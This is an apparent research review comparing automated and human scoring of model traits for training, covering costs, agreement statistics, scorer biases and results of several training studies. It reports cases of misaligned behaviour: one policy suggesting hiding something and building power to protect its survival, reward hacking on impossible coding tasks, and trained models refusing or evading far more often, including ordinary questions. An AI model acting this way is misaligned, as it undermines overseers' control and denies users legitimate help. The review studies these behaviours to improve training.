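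A simple formula shows when automation starts to save money. Let $F$ be the extra fixed cost of automation, and let $c_h$ and $c_a$ be the human and automated costs of scoring one response. Automation becomes cheaper once the number of responses exceeds:

$$n^{*} = \frac{F}{c_h - c_a}$$

Seven human scores take three and a half minutes, so $c_h$ is about $0.93 at the Prolific rate. The automated cost is between $0.003 and $0.03. Suppose building and testing the scorer takes a researcher 20 hours longer than recruiting raters would, at $50 an hour, and the human check costs $190. Then $F$ is $1,190 and $n^{*}$ is about 1,300 responses. Choosing a cheaper automated scorer barely changes this number, because people's time accounts for almost all of the cost of both methods.

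### Gains besides money

Projects usually revise their trait definitions after seeing the first results. Suppose a project decides, after scoring 10,000 responses, that corrigibility should include telling the user about a mistake before being asked. Rescoring that one trait would take people 83 hours and cost about $1,300. The models in Rao and Callison-Burch's test would take between half an hour and three and a half hours and cost between $4 and $41. People would also need to repeat some of their checks on the automated scorer, since one that applied the old definition well may not apply the new one well.

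Automated scoring can be easier to repeat exactly, but only if the model stays the same. Lee and colleagues warn that they can't guarantee exact reproduction of their results because Google may change the hosted models they used. Rao and Callison-Burch called their models by undated names, so the same request could reach a different version later. GPT-5.6 Luna also ran at a fixed temperature of 1.0, which makes its output vary between calls, so Rao and Callison-Burch sent a tenth of the texts again to measure how much the scores changed. Running an open-weight model on the project's own machines avoids the version problem, because the researchers can keep the exact files.

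Automation also spares people from reading disturbing text. Hakimi and colleagues list this as an advantage, citing work by Steiger and colleagues on psychological harm to workers who do such jobs. This benefit matters most for traits such as harmlessness, where the most informative responses are often the worst to read. People who check the scorer still have to read some of this text. In Hakimi and colleagues' own study, six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 comments, many of them hostile. But reading a few hundred responses for a check is a much smaller burden than reading 10,000, and a project can warn raters about the content and let them stop.

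### What a small project would notice

Automation may not save money for a project that scores 1,000 responses once. Human raters would need about 58 hours and cost around $930, which is less than the assumed fixed cost of a scorer. The $500,000 contract doesn't apply here because a small team would use a crowdwork platform or its own members. At 10,000 responses, automation would save nearly $8,000 after fixed costs, a significant amount for a project with a small grant.

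Speed probably matters more than price. A researcher who can rescore everything in an afternoon can try five versions of a trait definition in a week, whereas each new round of human ratings requires recruiting and paying raters, then waiting for them to finish.

Scoring responses live can cost more than the training itself. Mahmoud and colleagues' run used 16 graphics processors for about 36 hours, which would cost about $1,700 at an assumed $3 per processor per hour. By the estimates above, scoring the responses would cost more than that, even with the cheapest of the three general-purpose models. Spending less on the scorer is therefore an obvious way to save money, but it is risky because the policy learns from the scorer's mistakes.

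## How well do automated scores agree with human scores?

Automated scores usually agree with human scores slightly less often than two people agree with each other. The gap varies a lot between traits, and its apparent size depends on how a study measures agreement. Agreement also doesn't show whether a scorer is good enough to train on. A scorer that makes random mistakes and one that always favours long answers can agree with people equally often, but training on their scores would produce very different models.

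### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of responses to which two raters give the same score. It can be high by luck. Suppose two raters judge 100 responses, each passes 70, and they agree on 80:

| | Rater 2 passes | Rater 2 fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1 passes** | 60 | 10 |
| **Rater 1 fails** | 10 | 20 |

Two raters who each passed 70% of responses at random would both pass 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of them and both fail 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. They would agree 58% of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then:

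$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52$$

Kappa corrects raw agreement for the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction matters most when one verdict is very common, as it may be for harmlessness. If both raters pass 95% of responses, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so 92% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.16.

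On a five-point scale, ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as seriously as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements a larger penalty:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of responses that the first rater scores $i$ and the second scores $j$, $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty. Linear weights use the distance between the two scores, and quadratic weights use its square. The choice of weights has a large effect. If two raters use all five points equally often, agree on 60% of responses and differ by one point on the rest, plain kappa is 0.50, linear kappa is 0.75 and quadratic kappa is 0.90.

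Rank correlation, usually Spearman's $\rho$, compares only the order in which two scorers place the responses. It replaces each score with its rank and calculates the correlation between the two sets of ranks. If a scorer gives every response exactly one point more than a person does, their scores never match, but their rank correlation is 1. Such a scorer may be good enough for training, where only differences between rewards count, but not for a project that sets a pass mark.

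### How close automated scorers come to people

The most informative checks have at least two people score the same responses, so that the scorer's agreement with people can be compared with their agreement with each other. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5-nano to decide whether a policy's response was better than a reference response. To check its judgments, two authors independently judged 200 pairs from different points in training. They agreed with each other on 78% of pairs (kappa 0.53). GPT-5-nano agreed with one on 75.5% of pairs and the other on 75.0% (kappa 0.45 for both). Each percentage has a margin of error of about six points, so 200 pairs are too few to tell whether the model was worse than a person.

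Human agreement isn't a ceiling for a scorer. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each person independently gets a share $e$ of them wrong. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.78 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \approx 0.13$$

A perfect scorer would then agree with each person about 87% of the time. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5-nano's 75% agreement implies that it got about 16% wrong, slightly more than the people did. These estimates are rough because they ignore ties and assume people make mistakes independently. If the same fluent but wrong answer misled both authors, the calculation counts their agreement as correct.

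GPT-5-nano's mistakes also largely cancelled out in the overall preference rate. The two authors preferred the policy's response in 70.0% and 71.5% of pairs. GPT-5-nano preferred it in 68.5%, despite disagreeing with each author on about 50 pairs. An automated scorer can therefore be accurate enough to compare two models overall even if it is not accurate enough to reward individual responses.

Fu and colleagues collected overall preferences. Mahmoud and colleagues came closer to trait scoring by checking their reference panel against about 3,200 expert labels in each of two fields, medicine and science. Each label marked an individual criterion as met or unmet. The results are in macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. The F1 for a verdict is twice the number of cases where both raters gave it, divided by the total number of times the two raters gave it. In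 the 100-response example, F1 is 120/140 = 0.86 for passes and 40/60 = 0.67 for fails, so macro-F1 is 0.76.

Macro-F1 tends to be higher than kappa for the same level of agreement. When the scorer and the person pass the same share of responses, kappa is exactly twice the macro-F1 minus one, so 0.76 again corresponds to 0.52. The three panel members, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, had macro-F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, which would mean a kappa of about 0.59 to 0.63 if their pass rates matched the experts'. Mahmoud and colleagues place these results within the range of agreement between human experts on HealthBench and one other benchmark. The experts in those benchmarks judged different responses against different criteria, so this is a weaker comparison than having a second expert mark the same set.

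Beyond a certain point, stronger models brought little improvement. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 on the medical labels, GPT-OSS-120B 80.2 and GPT-5.4 79.7. Combining models didn't help either. A three-model panel that failed a criterion only when all three members failed it scored 80.5, slightly below Claude Opus 4.6 alone at 80.9. In a test on other responses, each panel member agreed with the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. The models seem to disagree with the experts in the same places, and voting can't correct errors they all share. Some of these disagreements may be the experts' mistakes, which would limit even a perfect model's score.

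### Agreement on individual traits

In *Principal Trait Analysis*, two volunteers and a small open model, Qwen3-4B, scored the same ten traits on a five-point scale. The traits described how students used an AI tutor, such as how much context they gave when asking for help, so the study is only indirect evidence about scoring a model's responses.

| Pair of raters | Same score | Within one point | Linear weighted kappa | Rank correlation |
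|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two volunteers | 43% | 70% | 0.447 | 0.621 |
| Model and first volunteer | 26% | 60% | 0.225 | 0.348 |
| Model and second volunteer | 33% | 75% | 0.340 | 0.598 |

Weighted kappa was lower between the model and either volunteer than between the two volunteers. Rank correlation was higher than kappa, and the researchers conclude that the model and the volunteers use the scale differently but agree more on the order. The claim that they use the scale differently is well supported. The model's scores averaged 0.56 points above the first volunteer's and 0.76 above the second's, and they were higher than the volunteers' average on all ten traits.

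The evidence for agreement on order is weaker. The two people's rank correlation was also higher than their kappa, and it was higher than both of the model's correlations. The calculation also pooled all 100 combinations of session and trait, so a scorer could do fairly well by recognizing that some traits are generally more common than others. Training requires the right order among responses on one trait.

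The results for single traits show two kinds of failure. For how specifically students described their task, the volunteers' kappa was −0.02 and their scores differed by 1.7 points on average. A scorer that always gave the midpoint between their two scores would still have missed each volunteer by 0.85 points on average, and the model missed by 1.05. The definition of this trait needs work before anyone can judge a scorer by it. For seeking conceptual clarification, the volunteers' kappa was 0.71 and they differed by only 0.5 points, but the model missed by 1.15. Here the volunteers shared an idea of the trait that the model's scores didn't match. These figures are imprecise because there were only ten sessions per trait, but a project can use the same comparison to decide whether to rewrite a definition or replace a scorer.

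*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared automated scorers with one of its authors on ten traits of model responses. The author read 100 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on anonymous model answers. For each trait, the author decided whether it was relevant to the pair and, if so, which response showed it more, without seeing the scorers' choices. The table gives the share of pairs on which each scorer picked the same response as the author, counting only pairs where both considered the trait relevant. Each scorer voted several times, and only unanimous votes counted.

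| Trait | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 90% | 92% | 93% | 92% |
| More structured formatting | 100% | 87% | 90% | 92% |
| More confident statements | 57% | 78% | 61% | 89% |
| More factually correct | 48% | 78% | 75% | 89% |

All four models could recognize length and formatting. Judging factual correctness requires knowledge of the subject, and GPT-4o-mini did no better than chance. GPT-5-mini's 89% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.78, because chance agreement is 50% when the responses are in random order.

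For the rest of the study, Findeis and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with a single vote, because GPT-5-mini and repeated voting both cost more. Its choices matched the author's 86% of the time across the ten traits, but only 61% of the time on factual correctness (a kappa of 0.22). A project training for truthfulness should therefore choose its scorer by how well it agrees with human judgments on that trait, rather than by its average agreement.

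These figures probably come from few relevant pairs. Gemini marked factual correctness as relevant in 30% of the 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations it annotated. If the 100-pair check was similar, the 61% comes from about 30 pairs, and the true rate could be between about 44% and 78%. The check also used only one person, so it doesn't show how well people agree with each other on these traits. The ten traits did not include corrigibility, so a project that wants to train it would have to run its own check.

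Scorers trained on human trait scores can do better. Researchers who study automated essay grading have large sets of such scores, and *Trait-Aware Policy Optimization for Autoregressive Multi-Trait Essay Scoring* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used them to train a small language model. On essays outside its training set, the model's quadratic weighted kappa with human scores was 0.78 for overall quality and averaged 0.72 across ten traits, ranging from 0.64 for voice to 0.76 for keeping to the prompt. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the tutoring study, which used linear weights.

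In the same research, HISK, an older system in the comparison, had a kappa of 0.72 for overall quality but averaged only 0.60 on the traits. A project that checks only an overall score can therefore miss weaker agreement on the traits. The newer model improved agreement on the traits much more than on the overall score. It needed thousands of human-scored essays on the same prompts, so it extends human scoring to new essays but doesn't remove the need for it.

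### Noise averages out and bias doesn't

Agreement measures combine two kinds of error that have very different effects. The publisher Manning's summary of a chapter from Lambert's textbook gives a rule of thumb: human data has high noise and low bias, while preference data from models has low noise and high bias. If bias is $b$, the standard deviation of the noise is $\sigma$, and a project averages $n$ independent scores, then the expected squared error is:

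$$\text{error} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Suppose human raters have no bias and a noise of 1 point, while an automated scorer has a bias of 0.4 points and a noise of 0.2. The expected squared error is 1.00 for one person and 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 for the automated scorer, which is the same as for the average of five people's scores.

| Scores averaged | People | Automated scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.200 |
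| 5 | 0.20 | 0.168 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.166 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.160 |

Running the scorer again barely helps, because repetition can only remove the 0.04 of error that comes from noise. The remaining 0.16 is more than the error from seven people, but few projects pay for that many per response. HelpSteer2 averaged 3.41, which would give an error of about 0.29 here, so on these assumptions the automated scorer would be more accurate.

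The case for human raters is stronger when the scores are used to train a reward model. The model learns from thousands of responses, so random errors on similar responses partly cancel, even if only one person rated each. It also learns any bias in the scores, because bias doesn't cancel.

The calculation also unrealistically assumes the same amount of noise on every response. *CleanRM* (2026), a study of reward models trained on unreliable feedback, argues that noise differs from one response to the next. People tend to give consistent verdicts when a response breaks an explicit instruction, but vary more when one response is more practical and the other more empathetic. If the noise is 0.3 points on an easy response, a single person has an error of 0.09 and beats the scorer. If it is 1.5 points on a contested one, it takes 15 people to get below the scorer's 0.16.

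Some of the apparent noise is real disagreement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too wordy. Neither user is mistaken, and the average of their scores may describe a preference that neither holds. Adding raters from the same group gives a more precise estimate of that group's preferences, which may differ from those of the model's users.

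### People share biases too

The rule of thumb's most doubtful claim is that human data has low bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists two shared errors among the common problems with preference data: longer answers look more helpful, and people prefer fluent answers even when they are wrong. If all the raters overrate a certain kind of answer by 0.3 points, the average of five has an error of 0.09 + 0.20 = 0.29, and it takes 15 raters to beat the automated scorer's minimum of 0.16. If their shared bias is as large as the scorer's 0.4, no number of raters can beat that minimum.

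Findeis and colleagues measured how strongly different raters favour longer responses. They used 10,000 conversations from MultiPref, a dataset in which experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same pairs of responses. Their measure multiplies the kappa between a rater's preference and the choice of the longer response by the share of pairs where length is relevant. A score of zero means the rater tends to favour neither longer nor shorter responses.

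| Rater | Preference for the more verbose response |
|---|---|
| Experts, two samples | 0.30 and 0.32 |
| Non-experts, two samples | 0.37 and 0.37 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.38 |

The model had the strongest preference for longer answers, but non-experts' was almost as strong. Replacing non-experts with experts made more difference to this preference than replacing them with the model. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so preferring them is a bias only when the extra text adds nothing. These figures don't separate useful length from padding.

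Biases that affect truthfulness are a bigger concern. In the Chatbot Arena data, people's votes tended to favour more confident answers (0.10) and slightly disfavour those that admitted limitations or uncertainty (−0.05). In about 5% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged that one response was more willing to agree with the user even when the user was wrong. Voters tended to choose that response (kappa 0.29), while MultiPref's raters tended to reject it in the 2% of pairs where Gemini found such a difference (kappa −0.36). Training on the two groups' preferences would therefore push a model in opposite directions on flattery. Gemini identified the flattering responses, so its mistakes could have affected both figures.

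Human data can also contain a bias that no rater has. *RLHF-V* (2023), a study of models that take both images and text, divides the difference between preferred and rejected responses into the behaviour people actually prefer, shallow features that happen to accompany it, and random variation in wording. A reward model can learn to reward the shallow features, as with apologies in the earlier example of stored scores. This may help explain why preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which isolated individual features of responses experimentally. The tests targeted features likely to mislead the models, so disagreement on ordinary responses should be lower.

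Agreement with human raters is a flawed test when a scorer shares their biases. If raters prefer confident mistakes, a scorer that also gives them high scores will agree with those raters more often than one that checks the facts. For truthfulness, at least part of the test set should therefore have answers that someone has verified against sources. Warmth has no such outside standard, so agreement with people may be the best test available.

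### Biases of automated scorers

Some biases are easy to turn into noise, such as position bias, a tendency to favour the first or second response in a comparison. Suppose a scorer's verdict depends on position in 20% of pairs. If the policy's response always comes first and the scorer favours the first position, the policy wins all of those pairs. If the order is random, the scorer gets about half of them right by chance, so it is wrong on about 10% of all pairs but no longer favours either side. Fu and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, had the scorer judge every pair in both orders, which identifies the pairs where its choice depends on the order. If it picked a different response each time, they counted half a win for each. Scoring one response at a time avoids position bias.

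Models also tend to prefer their own writing. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) measured this for two Llama models that ranked summaries. The smaller model had a self-preference score of 0.258 and the larger 0.238, and both were strongly biased against summaries written by people. Fine-tuning reduced both biases, most of all when the training data was human-written.

Self-preference matters a great deal when a project compares its model with a competitor's or with human writing. It matters less in reinforcement learning, because the policy writes all the responses and a bonus that applies equally to all of them has no effect. It could still affect training if the preference is really for a certain style, because some responses will have more of that style than others.

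Many scorers are too lenient. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues tested candidate scorers on responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, using the majority verdict of a reference panel of stronger models as the standard. On the science prompts, GPT-4o-mini passed criteria that the panel failed in 19.8% of cases and failed criteria that the panel passed in 4.4%, so its pass rate was about 15 points above the panel's. Qwen3-30B-A3B was far worse on the medical prompts, at 37.1% and 1.0%. For GPT-5 the two kinds of error were nearly balanced, at 4.4% and 3.0%. These figures show leniency compared with stronger models, but the high scores in the tutoring study are evidence that a small model can be lenient compared with people too.

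On a five-point scale, a lenient scorer can add the same amount to every response, which leaves the differences between them unchanged. With pass-or-fail criteria, leniency helps worse responses more, because it only changes the result on criteria that a response doesn't meet. Suppose one response meets nine criteria out of ten, another meets five, and the scorer wrongly passes 40% of unmet criteria. The first will score about 9.4 and the second about 7, so the gap shrinks from 4 to 2.4.

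A halo effect occurs when a good impression on one trait raises the scores for others. It is hard to measure because good qualities often do occur together. Findeis and colleagues found that their scorer tended to choose the same response as more factually correct, better formatted, longer and more confident. They consider these correlations plausible but say the scorer's biases may have exaggerated them. Human ratings have the same problem, since the very high correlation between helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2 could come from a halo effect or could exist because wrong answers are rarely helpful.

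*Principal Trait Analysis* used a separate call for each trait so that the score for one wouldn't affect the next. This may matter less for narrow criteria. When Mahmoud and colleagues had their scorers grade medical criteria one at a time instead of all together, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points. Even with separate calls, a response's tone could still affect every score. A more direct test of this is to rewrite some responses in a warmer tone without changing their factual claims, and see whether their truthfulness scores change.

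Responses A and B, from the example that combined truthfulness, corrigibility and warmth, show how much damage a halo effect can do. A's reward was 0.76 and B's was 0.68. B is the warmer of the two, and suppose its warmth leads the scorer to rate its truthfulness at 0.8 instead of 0.6:

$$R_B = (0.5 \times 0.8) + (0.3 \times 0.6) + (0.2 \times 1.0) = 0.78$$

B now beats A, so training favours the less truthful response. Overrating B's truthfulness by more than 0.16 would be enough to reverse the order, because truthfulness has half the weight and the original gap was 0.08. If the scorer had overrated both responses by 0.2, A's reward would have risen to 0.86 and A would have stayed ahead.

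A team can check for this problem by calculating the scorer's average error separately for warm and plain responses, and for long and short ones. The overall agreement figure could easily hide it. If responses like B make up 5% of a test set, a scorer can get every one of them wrong and still agree with people on 95% of responses, and training on its scores then rewards a policy for writing more of them.

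## Do models trained on automated scores acquire the intended traits?

Training on automated scores usually improves a model's results on tests of the intended traits, often including tests that don't resemble the training. It is less certain how much of that improvement people would notice, because automated scorers also mark most of the tests. In an early comparison of human and automated feedback, people judged the results, but they rated the overall quality of summaries and chat rather than specific traits. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published trait studies, but none includes a matching model trained on human trait scores, so they don't directly test the effect of replacing human raters.

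### Human and automated feedback head to head

Lee and colleagues trained two copies of the same small model from Google's PaLM 2 family, one on human feedback and the other on AI feedback. The reward models for both learned from the same pairs of responses. The human labels came from existing datasets, and a much larger PaLM 2 model produced the AI labels by choosing the better response in each pair. People then ranked the trained models' summaries and helpful chat responses from best to worst. In a third task, they marked each response as harmless or harmful.

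Training made the summaries longer, which could have influenced the raters. The average was 164 characters with AI feedback and 161 with human feedback, compared with 132 for the starting model. Lee and colleagues adjusted for this with a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\!\left(a + b\,\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\right)$$

Here $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of the two responses, and the regression estimates $a$ and $b$ from the raters' choices. Setting the ratio to 1 gives the expected win rate for responses of equal length.

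| Result | As judged | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI feedback beats starting model | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human feedback beats starting model | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI feedback beats human feedback | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful chat: AI feedback beats starting model | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful chat: human feedback beats starting model | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful chat: AI feedback beats human feedback | 52% | 50% |
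| Harmless responses, starting model | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless responses, human feedback | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless responses, AI feedback | 88% | 91% |

Raters had no clear preference between responses from models trained on human feedback and those from models trained on AI feedback, either on summaries or in helpful chat. But the experiments used about 2,000 sets of responses in total, so each comparison probably rests on several hundred and could easily miss a true gap of three or four points. On summaries, length accounts for more than half of each model's advantage over the starting model.

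AI feedback did significantly better than human feedback on harmlessness, but this may be due more to the particular labels than to who judges harm better. Lee and colleagues wrote the instructions for PaLM 2 themselves, while the human labels came from an older Anthropic dataset whose raters had chosen the safer of two responses. The human labels may therefore have matched the evaluators' idea of harm less closely. The evaluators also judged only harm, so a policy could have scored better by avoiding questions.

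Agreement with human labels did not predict these results well. On helpful chat, the reward model trained on human labels predicted unseen human preferences 76.0% of the time and the one trained on AI labels 67.8%, yet the resulting policies tied. The test favoured the first model because the unseen preferences came from the same dataset as its training labels. But Lee and colleagues also compared two sets of AI labels for summaries, and the less accurate reward model (74.2% against 77.9%) produced the better policy. A project can use agreement to rule out bad scorers, but it needs to train on the scores of the reasonable ones and have people judge the results to choose between them.

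Even a weak labeler was useful for training. When the small PaLM 2 model labelled the summaries itself, it agreed with people only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the large model. In 56% of pairs, it chose the same position after the summaries were swapped, but averaging the labels from both orders probably cancelled much of this bias. The policy trained on its labels beat the starting model 68% of the time. Adjusted for length, its win rate was 59%, the same as with the large labeler.

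Using the small model to score responses live, without a reward model, worked better still. The resulting policy beat the starting model 74% of the time, or 65% adjusted for length. People also preferred it to the policy trained on the small model's stored labels in 60% of direct comparisons, which is some evidence that live scoring's advantage on new responses matters in practice.

Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model on human and AI labels together, for summaries only. The resulting policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained with human labels alone. The difference wasn't significant, and raters liked the two equally. The human dataset already contained 92,000 comparisons, so extra AI labels for the same quality may have added little. Mixing could still help when human labels are scarce, or when the two kinds of label cover different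 qualities.

### Five unwanted traits and one general principle

Anthropic's *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* targeted five traits in a model: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication; a tendency to seek risk; and insistence on having its own identity. The researchers wanted to change what the model said and did not claim that it had real desires.

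The researchers had a language model write questions that might bring out each trait. A small model, partly trained on human feedback for helpfulness, wrote two responses to each question. A 175-billion-parameter model then received the question, both responses and one of four principles about the trait, chosen at random, and assigned each response a probability of being better. The researchers trained a trait preference model on these probabilities.

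The preference model trained on automated scores for the five traits was tested on nine sets of roughly 1,000 questions, each with a harmless answer and at least one risky one. It scored the harmless answer higher much more often than Anthropic's preference models trained on human feedback did. But those models had learned from people's judgments of helpfulness and harm, so the result doesn't show that human ratings of the five traits would have worked any worse.

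A preference model with 52 billion parameters could recognize a desire for survival but did badly on several subtler traits, which only the 175-billion version handled well. For writing the responses, however, a model with 6.4 billion parameters produced better training data than one with 175 billion. The researchers suggest this was because its responses were more varied. Varied responses may therefore be more useful for training than better-written ones.

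As the trait preference models grew, they became better at recognizing the five traits but less accurate at predicting which responses crowdworkers considered less harmful. They were also less accurate at this than the preference model trained on human feedback about helpfulness and harm.

The researchers then replaced the trait principles with nine wordings of a single idea, doing what is best for humanity. With the same questions and responses, this preference model came close to the trait version on several tests. Its main weakness was identity, where it scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time. The harm to humanity may be easier to infer when an AI seeks power than when it claims an identity, so a trait like this probably needs its own definition.

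None of the policies in the study learned from the five-trait preference model. The researchers used it as a judge and trained three policies on other rewards, all starting from a model with some training on human helpfulness feedback:

- AI labels based on the general principle, with no human labels
- the same AI labels plus an equal number of human helpfulness labels
- human helpfulness labels plus AI harmlessness labels based on Anthropic's earlier constitution

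The main test used 65 questions about the five traits that a model trained only for helpfulness had repeatedly answered badly. The trait preference model rated both general-principle policies as expressing the traits much less than the policy based on the earlier constitution. For example, when asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, the earlier-constitution policy suggested hiding it and building up power to deter others. The policy trained with general-principle and human helpfulness labels answered that it wouldn't deceive or harm anyone just to survive.

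The policy with only AI labels became evasive after about 250 training steps. It answered the survival question by saying that it wasn't designed to give such advice and recommending human experts. Crowdworkers found it less and less helpful as training continued. They eventually rated it as less harmless too, because they had been instructed to penalize evasion when both responses were harmless. Yet an automated harmfulness score, from a model fitted to earlier human ratings, showed it becoming the most harmless of the three, because that score didn't penalize evasion.

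The human helpfulness labels prevented this. Mixing human and AI labels helped here, unlike in Lee and colleagues' experiment on summaries, because the human labels covered a quality that the AI labels left out.

Evasion also makes the traits harder to test. The researchers asked the policies whether they would make various statements about personality, politics and goals. The general-principle policies answered "no" to nearly all of them, including the statement "I believe we should welcome immigrants into our country". Their longer answers show that they were declining to give any opinion. A "no" to a statement about wanting power could come from the same habit, so it is weak evidence that training changed that trait.

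### Fifteen beneficial traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI trained for desirable traits. They gave a language model descriptions of a trait and a domain and had it write a realistic conversation to test the trait. The fifteen traits include truthfulness, corrigibility, fairness and "bounded initiative", which means moving an unclear task forward in steps that people can review and reverse. The twelve domains range from health and law to creative writing and national security. The researchers steered this language model toward cases with conflicting interests or uncertain facts, where neither eager help nor a flat refusal would be good. Each conversation had its own criteria for judging the trait.

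These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and standard data made up the other 95%. A baseline model had the same starting point and amount of computation but trained only on standard data. The researchers compared the two on new conversations covering seven of the traits:

| Trait | Baseline | With trait training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0.371 | 0.542 | 0.171 |
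| Metacognitive transparency | 0.323 | 0.467 | 0.144 |
| Corrigibility | 0.264 | 0.468 | 0.204 |
| Downside-aware planning | 0.372 | 0.576 | 0.204 |
| Power-asymmetry awareness | 0.499 | 0.724 | 0.225 |
| Anti-hierarchy governance | 0.515 | 0.752 | 0.237 |
| Universalizable fairness | 0.532 | 0.764 | 0.232 |
| **Overall** | **0.406** | **0.607** | **0.201** |

Metacognitive transparency means showing assumptions, uncertainty and corrections clearly enough for a person to inspect them. Anti-hierarchy governance means favouring open criteria and shared decisions over prestige or dominance.

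Every trait improved by a fairly similar amount, but corrigibility and metacognitive transparency still scored below 0.5. Because the model trained on all fifteen traits together, the results don't show whether each trait's criteria improved that trait or the model simply behaved better in general. Jagadeesh and colleagues lean toward the explanation that the traits share an underlying tendency, partly because scores on different alignment tests are somewhat correlated across OpenAI's models. Training on one trait and measuring the others would be more useful for a project meant to raise corrigibility without changing warmth.

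A trait's name can also be a poor guide to what its score measures. When the researchers compared the scores of several OpenAI models, results on an internal factuality test correlated most strongly with metacognitive transparency (0.93), although one might have expected the strongest correlation to be with truthfulness.

### Gains beyond the training conversations

Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran 53 evaluations that others had built separately, on subjects such as deception, reward hacking, safety and health. The trait-trained model did better than the baseline on 44, including 30 where the difference was significant. It did significantly worse on three. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points.

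Sixteen of these evaluations used prompts from real use of OpenAI's products. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The gap could reflect differences in difficulty or subject, among other things, or the model could be behaving better when a prompt looks like a test. Still, 3.6 points may be a better guide to what users would notice.

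Two further runs tested whether the gains depended on training and evaluating the model on similar subjects. In one, all the trait conversations were about health, and the evaluations covered other subjects. The model did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, 14 of them significantly, and significantly worse on one. On impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The other run excluded health and science conversations, and the model still improved on health and mental health evaluations, some of which used criteria written by physicians.

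To test whether the conversations alone could explain the gains, a control run used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. The resulting model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait-trained model improved on seven. The gains therefore depended heavily on the scoring criteria. In Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiment, automated ratings also produced a better model when the scorer had a rubric for each prompt. Both experiments compare one kind of automated or unspecified score with another, so they show the value of specific criteria but not whether people or automated scorers should apply them.

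### Better answers or more refusals?

The trait-trained model refused more often than the baseline. Its refusal rate was 23.9% versus 13.2% on alignment evaluations, 2.7% versus 1.5% in everyday chat, and 40% versus 7% on an evaluation of users' emotional reliance on the model.

To see whether refusals explained the improvement, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the two models only on prompts that both had answered. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average gain was 0.199 on the seven trait evaluations, which closely resembled the training, but only 0.061 on the other 13.

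Some of the gains almost disappeared:

| Evaluation | Change on prompts both models answered |
|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacking in impossible coding tasks | +0.218 |
| Medical questions | +0.078 |
| Avoiding deceptive tool use | +0.072 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour guidelines | +0.016 |
| Avoiding deception in tasks with images or other media | +0.011 |
| Avoiding scheming | +0.002 |
| Avoiding deception in the model's reasoning | −0.003 |

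This comparison can understate the benefit of training, because it leaves out cases where refusing was right. If a user asks for help with a deception, for instance, a model that starts refusing has improved. But the figures suggest that on several deception and scheming tests, the model mainly learned when to decline. The gains on medical questions and coding are better evidence that its answers improved.

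In one of the study's examples, the trait-trained model improves on the baseline without refusing the request. A user asks for an encyclopedia-style paragraph describing an explosion as a confirmed airstrike, although no one has independently investigated it. The baseline presents the crater and metal fragments as established facts. The trait-trained model writes a usable paragraph that separates the confirmed explosion from the activists' claims.

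The trained behaviour was also harder to undo with prompts. When the researchers told the models to act as a careless medical adviser, the baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the trait-trained model also kept more of its good behaviour than a model that hadn't yet had reinforcement learning, but training on standard data might have provided some of the same protection.

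### What the OpenAI study leaves open about human raters

Jagadeesh and colleagues don't say whether a person or a model scored responses against the criteria during training. It was almost certainly a model, since people could hardly have scored responses as fast as the policy produced them. The researchers also don't report checking these scores against human judgments.

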